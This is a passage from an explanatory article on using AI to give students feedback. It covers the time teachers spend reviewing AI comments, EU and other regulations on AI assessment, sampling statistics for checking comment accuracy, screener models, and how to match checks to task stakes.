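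The assistants produced much more feedback in the same time, with almost twice as many words per essay. A course could instead have asked for fewer comments and shortened the assistants' hours. AI can save time on writing, but a careful reviewer still has to read the essays. The expert who checked the AI's scoring needed more than 13 hours for 60 essays, or about 13 minutes each, without writing any comments. At that rate, 150 essays would take more than 32 hours, though paragraph-length answers would take far less.

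Reports of large time savings usually leave out the time teachers spend reviewing. *NUS students create AI marking tool for teachers* (Chan, 2026) describes Ren, a tool tried at the National University of Singapore. Marking written work by 490 students had taken six weeks, and with Ren it took five minutes "for a first pass". Teachers then reviewed, edited and approved every grade and comment, but the article doesn't say how long that took. At three minutes per student, it would take 24.5 hours, which could still be a large saving.

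One of Ren's founders says that teachers accept 80% to 90% of its comments without changes by the second or third assignment. The comments may improve because the system learns from each teacher's edits, but teachers may also check less carefully as they get used to it. Either change would raise the acceptance rate and shorten review time, so neither measure shows whether quality has gone up or down. Planting a few errors in the comments on the first and third assignments would help show whether teachers are checking less carefully.

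In the British trial of AI marking tools, universities and colleges had to keep a human overseeing the marking. According to Times Higher Education, the initial findings were that oversight was more complicated than it first appeared and might not save academics any time in the long run.

Teachers can therefore give fast feedback or carefully checked feedback more easily than feedback that is both. Careful review may still be worth the time if it gives students better comments, as it seems to have done in Michigan. But a school that adopts AI to cut workload and judges it by the hours saved gives teachers a reason to check less.

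### When teachers rely on AI for more than comments

A teacher can review AI feedback well only if they could have judged the work without it. Winstone's worry that lecturers will lose the skill of giving feedback is hard to test, but a trial in Turkey offers some evidence about what happens when teachers depend on AI more generally. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned teachers in a private chain of middle and high schools either to receive an AI teaching assistant or to teach as usual. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 and covered 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students.

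Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports that students whose teachers had the AI assistant found their courses less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. Their exam results did not change on average, but among students whose teachers were already weaker, judged by their classes' earlier marks, achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. There was no reliable sign of harm among students with stronger teachers.

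The trial provides evidence about dependence on AI in teaching, but little about whether AI comments help or harm students. About two-thirds of the teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they can't say why motivation fell. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the trial compared one customised assistant with whatever teachers would otherwise have done.

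Teachers' use of the assistant does resemble the Tutoria records, however. The median conversation contained only two prompts, so teachers seldom asked for more than one round of changes. Interviewed for Barshay's (2026) *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, Sungu suggests that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft and adapt it, while weaker teachers use it as it is. The researchers did not test this. If it is also true of feedback, teacher review would give the least protection to students whose teachers are least able to spot a bad comment.

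## What oversight should consist of

Teachers overlook many mistakes in AI drafts, so oversight has to involve more than clicking "approve". The law sets a minimum level of oversight for some uses of AI in education, but for practice work it mostly lets schools decide.

### What EU law covers

The European Union's AI Act, which has some of the most detailed rules, reserves strict duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, including several in education. The wording most relevant to feedback, quoted in a presentation by Limante (2026), covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", including when schools use the outcomes to "steer the learning process". Taken literally, this describes formative assessment, because a tool that flags a student as misunderstanding evaporation and sets them another exercise is steering their learning.

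The European Commission, the EU's executive body, reads the wording more narrowly in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). The guidelines treat a tool as high-risk if it helps decide a final grade, or an intermediate grade that counts towards one. This excludes tools that give feedback during ongoing learning, such as tutoring software, programs that adjust the difficulty of exercises, and pronunciation tools whose comments only the student uses. A system that proposes grades for tests that count is high-risk even if a teacher has the last word.

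On this reading, low-stakes practice tools are exempt, but this isn't fully settled. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment as a draft until 23 July 2026, before formal adoption, and a court could still read the Act more literally. The draft also seems slightly inconsistent, because it lists automatically steering a student's later lessons as one use of the evaluations it describes, yet exempts software that adjusts difficulty.

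The duties for high-risk uses in education were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national supervisory bodies were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Such a change could easily happen to a feedback tool whose supplier replaces the model every few months. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

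Once the duties apply, Article 14 of the Act will require that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding it and staying alert to automation bias. Article 26 will require schools to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Neither article requires a teacher to read every comment. In *Testing the Applicability of a Governance Checklist*, Manganello, Nico and colleagues tried out a checklist for Italian universities and describe the sector's self-assessment frameworks as underdeveloped.

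Some parts of the Act already apply to practice tools. Organisations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, a duty that the July regulation softened. The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists emotion recognition in education institutions among the banned practices, in force since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A role-play tool that infers from a student's voice or face whether they feel nervous or sympathetic could therefore break the law, although the Commission's earlier guidelines on banned practices may permit this in training if the results can't affect the student's evaluation. Comments on the words in a transcript are much less likely to break the law.

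### England and South Korea

England relies mainly on guidance. In 2025 the Department for Education accepted AI for low-stakes marking, such as homework and quizzes, provided that teachers check the results. Ofqual, the exams regulator, does not allow exam boards to use AI as the only marker. The department's safety standards for AI products in schools cover matters such as filtering harmful content, monitoring use and protecting pupils' data. A product could meet these standards and still mark the puddle student's wrong answer as right, so a school can't treat compliance as evidence of accuracy.

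South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, goes further. It classes the evaluation of school pupils as a "high-impact" use of AI, for which the companies responsible must provide human oversight.

### Checks before students see anything

The one-hour check on ten marked pieces can expose leniency, bunching and unstable verdicts. The teacher should keep the ten pieces. When the supplier changes the model or the department rewrites a criterion, the teacher can spend a few minutes running them again and comparing the new verdicts with the old ones.

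This kind of check is good at finding recurring mistakes. Testing GPT-4 on a few old answers to each question would probably have exposed the wrong table it kept using in the Munich statistics exam. It helps to include some awkward answers, such as a correct one in an unusual form or a fluent one that is wrong. If the task is new and has no marked work, the teacher can write a few answers containing the usual mistakes.

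The check will miss rare mistakes and any caused by an answer the teacher didn't anticipate. It also can't show how well the system works once students learn what it rewards.

### Reading every comment and the empty box

A teacher who reads every comment can catch individual mistakes, but the experts in the teaching-video experiment caught only 44% of the planted errors, even after scoring the videos themselves. How well teachers catch mistakes depends heavily on whether they form an opinion of the work or only look for something odd in the comment, and the software's design can encourage either approach.

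Before building FeedbackWriter, Lu and colleagues held 20 one-hour sessions in which five experienced teaching assistants thought aloud while comparing AI-generated comments with ones they had already written in their usual way. They found that, after reading an essay, the assistants took one rubric item at a time, looked for the relevant sentences, judged them and drafted a comment. Finding the sentences took especially long, so FeedbackWriter highlights them for each item and lets the assistant change the highlighting. This saves effort, but an assistant who reads only the highlighted sentences could miss a contradiction two paragraphs later.

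The boxes for the final comment and the score were deliberately left empty. A teacher who only clicks "next" therefore sends nothing, and the gap is obvious, whereas with a pre-filled box the same teacher would send the AI's comment. An empty box also makes accepting a suggestion take some effort. This narrows the difference in effort between accepting and correcting, which matters because people correct AI suggestions less when doing so takes extra work.

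An assistant can still insert a suggestion without thinking. The Michigan trial didn't compare an empty box with a filled one, so nobody knows how many mistakes the design prevents. A stricter version would hide the AI's judgement on the most important criterion until the teacher had entered their own. This would take longer, but it would give the school two independent judgements to compare, which an acceptance rate can't provide.

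### Reading a random sample

Suppose a tool has produced thousands of comments, and a teacher picks 30 at random and finds nothing wrong. It is tempting to conclude that the tool hardly ever makes mistakes. But if a share p of all the comments were wrong, the chance of picking 30 good ones would be (1 − p)³⁰. The usual standard, 95% confidence, rules out any error rate that would give such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The limit is therefore the p for which

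(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If a teacher checks 30 randomly chosen comments and finds no errors, up to about one comment in ten could still be wrong. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, at 95% confidence. The table shows how many error-free random checks are needed to rule out error rates above a given level.

| To rule out an error rate above | Checks needed with no errors |
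|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

One error in 30 checks raises the upper limit on the error rate from about 10% to 15%. With one error, ruling out a rate above 2% takes 236 checks instead of 149.

The calculation also assumes that the teacher notices every error in the sample. A teacher who notices only 44%, as in the video experiment, could find no errors in 30 comments even if the error rate were about 22%. Sampling works better if the teacher judges the student's answer before reading the comment.

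A teacher with only 150 comments can't get much certainty from a sample. If the teacher reads 30 and finds no faults, as many as 12 of the 150 could still be faulty. Lowering that maximum to three (2%) would mean reading about 79 comments, more than half, and finding no faults. A supplier with thousands of comments can easily check 150, and so can a group of schools. For example, ten teachers who use the same tool, rubric and task could each read 15 random comments and pool the results.

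The sample has to be random, because the first 30 comments in the pile may all come from one class. It should also include some comments from every question, since the errors in Munich clustered in a few questions, and extra comments that told students their work was fine. With these extra comments, the sample no longer gives the overall error rate directly, but it includes more of the mistakes that do the most harm.

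A teacher who checks a sample of the comments can correct only the ones they read. If one of those is wrong, the teacher has to look for the same mistake in the others and tell any students who have already received a comment containing it.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a teacher

Software can also send routine comments straight to students and hold back doubtful ones for a teacher. One way to identify the doubtful ones is to run the model several times on the same piece of work and see whether its verdict changes.

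A teacher who reviews only the pieces on which the AI's verdict changes between runs can miss mistakes the AI makes consistently. In the invented results for ten pieces, the verdict changed on B, D and I, so the teacher would see those three. But the AI's middle verdict differed from the teacher's on six pieces (A, B, C, E, I and J). The teacher would catch the mistakes on B and I and miss the other four, including the most serious one, on A.

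Holding back pieces when two companies' models disagree about them has a similar weakness, because models tend to make the same mistakes, as the OpRaise team found with essays.

Simple rules can catch some errors that repeated runs miss. A few lines of code can check whether the words the model quotes as evidence appear in the student's answer, or whether the comment contains the number or term the student was supposed to find. Teachers can also ask to see every comment for students who struggled with the last task. These rules don't depend on the model's judgement, so they can catch faults it overlooks, but only those that somebody anticipated.

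### A second model that screens comments

A more ambitious method is to have another model review each comment before the student sees it. *DeanLLM*, by Qian, Cheng and colleagues, describes a system that rates comments on 16 qualities, covering content, educational value and the risk of invented or contradictory claims. If a comment falls short, the system asks the first model to write another, and it can choose the best of several. The researchers tested how closely different reviewing models matched experts' ratings of comments on made-up computer science submissions modelled on real coursework.

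Models that were simply prompted to review comments, with or without examples, had only limited agreement with the experts on the quality of the content. A version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the experts' scores did best, with 79.8% accuracy and a kappa of 0.686. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were particularly good at spotting invented or contradictory claims. A teacher who asks another chatbot whether a comment is good is relying on simple prompting, and few schools have the expert scores needed to train a model further.

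The effect of a screener's mistakes depends on what happens next. Suppose 70 of 1,000 comments are faulty, about the rate in Munich, and the screener correctly classifies 80% of both faulty and sound comments. Equal accuracy on both is an assumption for illustration, since the 79.8% covers all the ratings together.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 56 | 14 |
| Sound | 186 | 744 |

The error rate among the comments that students receive straight away falls from 7% to under 2%, and the teacher reads 242 comments instead of 1,000. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but more than three-quarters of the flagged comments are sound, so a teacher may soon start approving them without checking carefully. The benefit also shrinks if the screener overlooks the mistakes the first model makes. A screener from a different company may help, though probably less than one might hope.

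*FeedEval* (Chu, Kim and Yi, 2026) describes a system that chooses between comments on essays. GPT-5.1 writes eight comments on each quality of an essay, such as organisation or word choice. Three specially trained models rate how specific, helpful and valid each comment is, and the system picks the one with the best average rating. When the system compared pairs of comments, its choices closely matched those of three education experts.

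The definitions of these qualities limit what the system can do in a classroom. Specificity combines the share of the comment's sentences that refer to the essay with the share of the essay's sentences that the comment refers to. A comment that concentrates on one serious flaw therefore scores lower than one that covers the whole essay, although many students need the first. Validity is whether the comment fits the rubric's description of the score the essay received, so a comment that matches a wrong score will still pass. The researchers also left out whether a comment gives away the answer, because an essay has no single right answer, but this matters a lot in explanation tasks.

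Choosing the best of eight comments doesn't help when all eight contain the same mistake. Essays improved more with the comments that FeedEval ranked highest, but small language models, rather than students, revised the essays.

### What students and records can add

Students can report mistakes if the software has a button for it and a teacher reads the reports. In one study cited by Lu and colleagues, students who didn't know where comments on their academic writing came from rejected more than 40% of the AI comments and fewer than 20% of their instructors'. So students do question comments, and some of their objections will be right. For example, the Munich students who lost the mark for writing 0.3021 euros had good reason to complain.

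A lack of complaints from students is poor evidence that the comments are good. A student who receives undeserved praise has no reason to complain and may not notice the error. Weaker students are also less likely to spot a mistake or feel confident enough to challenge it. Students' queries are still useful, because a student who explains why they disagree with a comment shows the teacher how they are thinking, even when the comment was right.

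Schools should keep records so that mistakes can be corrected once someone finds them. For each comment, the school should be able to find the student's work as the model received it, the rubric and prompt, the model version, the AI's draft, and the teacher's changes. If a teacher then discovers that the model misread one question, they can find every student who got the faulty comment. The school needs to limit who can see these records and how long it keeps them, since they contain children's unfinished work.

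### Matching the checks to the task

No published study seems to have compared these arrangements, so matching them to tasks is a matter of judgement. The table sets out a reasonable starting point.

| Task | Practice that never counts | Work that counts towards a grade |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | AI comments directly on what the student said. A teacher watches a random sample of recordings. | A qualified person watches the whole performance and decides on a mark before seeing AI comments. |
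| Search | AI comments directly on the answer and the student's notes on sources. A teacher opens the sources for a random sample. | A teacher judges the sources. AI only checks whether the answer includes specific points. |
| Explanation | AI comments directly after a check on marked work. A teacher reads a random sample from each question. | A teacher reads every answer and records a verdict on the main idea before seeing the AI's. |

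In role-play practice, AI can tell a medical student that they forgot to ask about allergies, or a pupil that they used the wrong tense. Comments on warmth, timing and body language should come from someone who was watching. The teacher can also use the sampled recordings to check the transcripts.

For search tasks, the prompt should tell the model not to praise a source it hasn't seen. When the stakes are higher, a model that reads only the answer should not judge the sources. But the models that Baumartz and colleagues tested did well in medicine at checking answers for specific points, so a school could allow this after comparing a model's results on each criterion with the school's own marking.

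Explanation tasks are the best candidates for AI feedback that goes straight to students, because the model has everything the student wrote and a teacher can check a comment quickly. This applies mainly to students who know enough to doubt a bad comment. If a twelve-year-old is learning about evaporation for the first time, a teacher should read the comments on the main idea before the student does, even if the work is ungraded, but could leave comments on spelling unchecked.

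When the stakes are higher, whether teachers mark before or after using AI may also matter legally. The European Commission would exempt software that checks teachers' existing marks for inconsistencies, as long as it doesn't replace or influence those marks and a person reviews what it flags. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile students.

### When practice starts to count

Practice can turn into graded work without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a science teacher has students write a short explanation every week, and the software gives each one a comment and a score. In June, the teacher can't decide between two grades for a student and uses the scores on the dashboard to choose.

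The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives a very similar example. An AI learning assistant writes a report on each student after every unit, with grades and suggestions for improvement. The assistant supports formative assessment, but it becomes high-risk because teachers also use the reports when deciding end-of-period grades. Its software can be identical to an exempt system's. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that uses an exempt system for a high-risk purpose its supplier didn't intend can also take on the supplier's legal duties, which few schools could meet.

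Averaging a year of scores reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If each score is typically off by five marks in either direction, the average of ten is typically off by only about 1.6. But if the system scores everyone seven marks too high, the average will also be seven marks too high.

Work counts as soon as the AI's judgement of it can change a grade, even slightly, so schools should decide before the first task whether the AI's scores will count. If the scores will never count, they should stay out of the gradebook, and grades should come from new work that a teacher has marked. If they will count, the stricter checks have to begin in the first week, because nobody can tell in June which unchecked scores from October were wrong. A teacher who wants to use practice work to settle a borderline case should reread the work and ignore the scores.

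Students should know whether their work is practice or counts toward their grade. If they think a practice answer might affect their grade, they have a reason to write something safe and hide what they don't understand, and the teacher loses the evidence that practice is supposed to provide. Giving credit for handing in the work, whatever its quality, avoids this problem.

### Whether the checks are worth the time

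For some tasks, this oversight uses up the time that AI was meant to save. Suppose a teacher needs four minutes to read a student's short explanation and write a comment, but two minutes to read it and check an AI comment. If testing the system beforehand takes an hour, the teacher saves time only after the first 30 explanations.

| Pieces of work | Teacher writes the comments | Test, then read every AI comment | Test, then read 30 at random |
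|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 150 | 10 hours | 6 hours | 2 hours |

On the invented timings used here, AI saves no time for one class and a task that the teacher will use only once, so the teacher may as well write the comments. With five classes, reading every AI comment saves four hours and reading a sample saves eight. The savings grow if the department sets the same task next year, because the test then needs only a quick repeat. A teacher who needs nearly as long to check a comment as to write one should use their own timings before buying anything.

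Oversight can protect students from mistakes and also show teachers what their students misunderstand. Winstone worries that teachers who stop reading student work will stop knowing where their students are struggling. A teacher who reads 30 random answers out of 150 and finds that half say puddles boil can be fairly sure that between a third and two-thirds of all the students think so, which is enough to justify changing the next lesson.

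A busy teacher may skip even well-designed checks. Software can make this harder by withholding the whole batch of comments until the teacher has recorded a verdict on each sampled piece. The teacher could enter verdicts without reading, but the school could estimate how often that happens by planting a few errors in the sample.

Most of the time saving disappears when the stakes are higher. The Michigan assistants, who reviewed every suggestion, took about as long with AI as without it, although their students got much more feedback. A school that can't spare that time can use AI for feedback on practice work and leave work that counts toward grades to its teachers.
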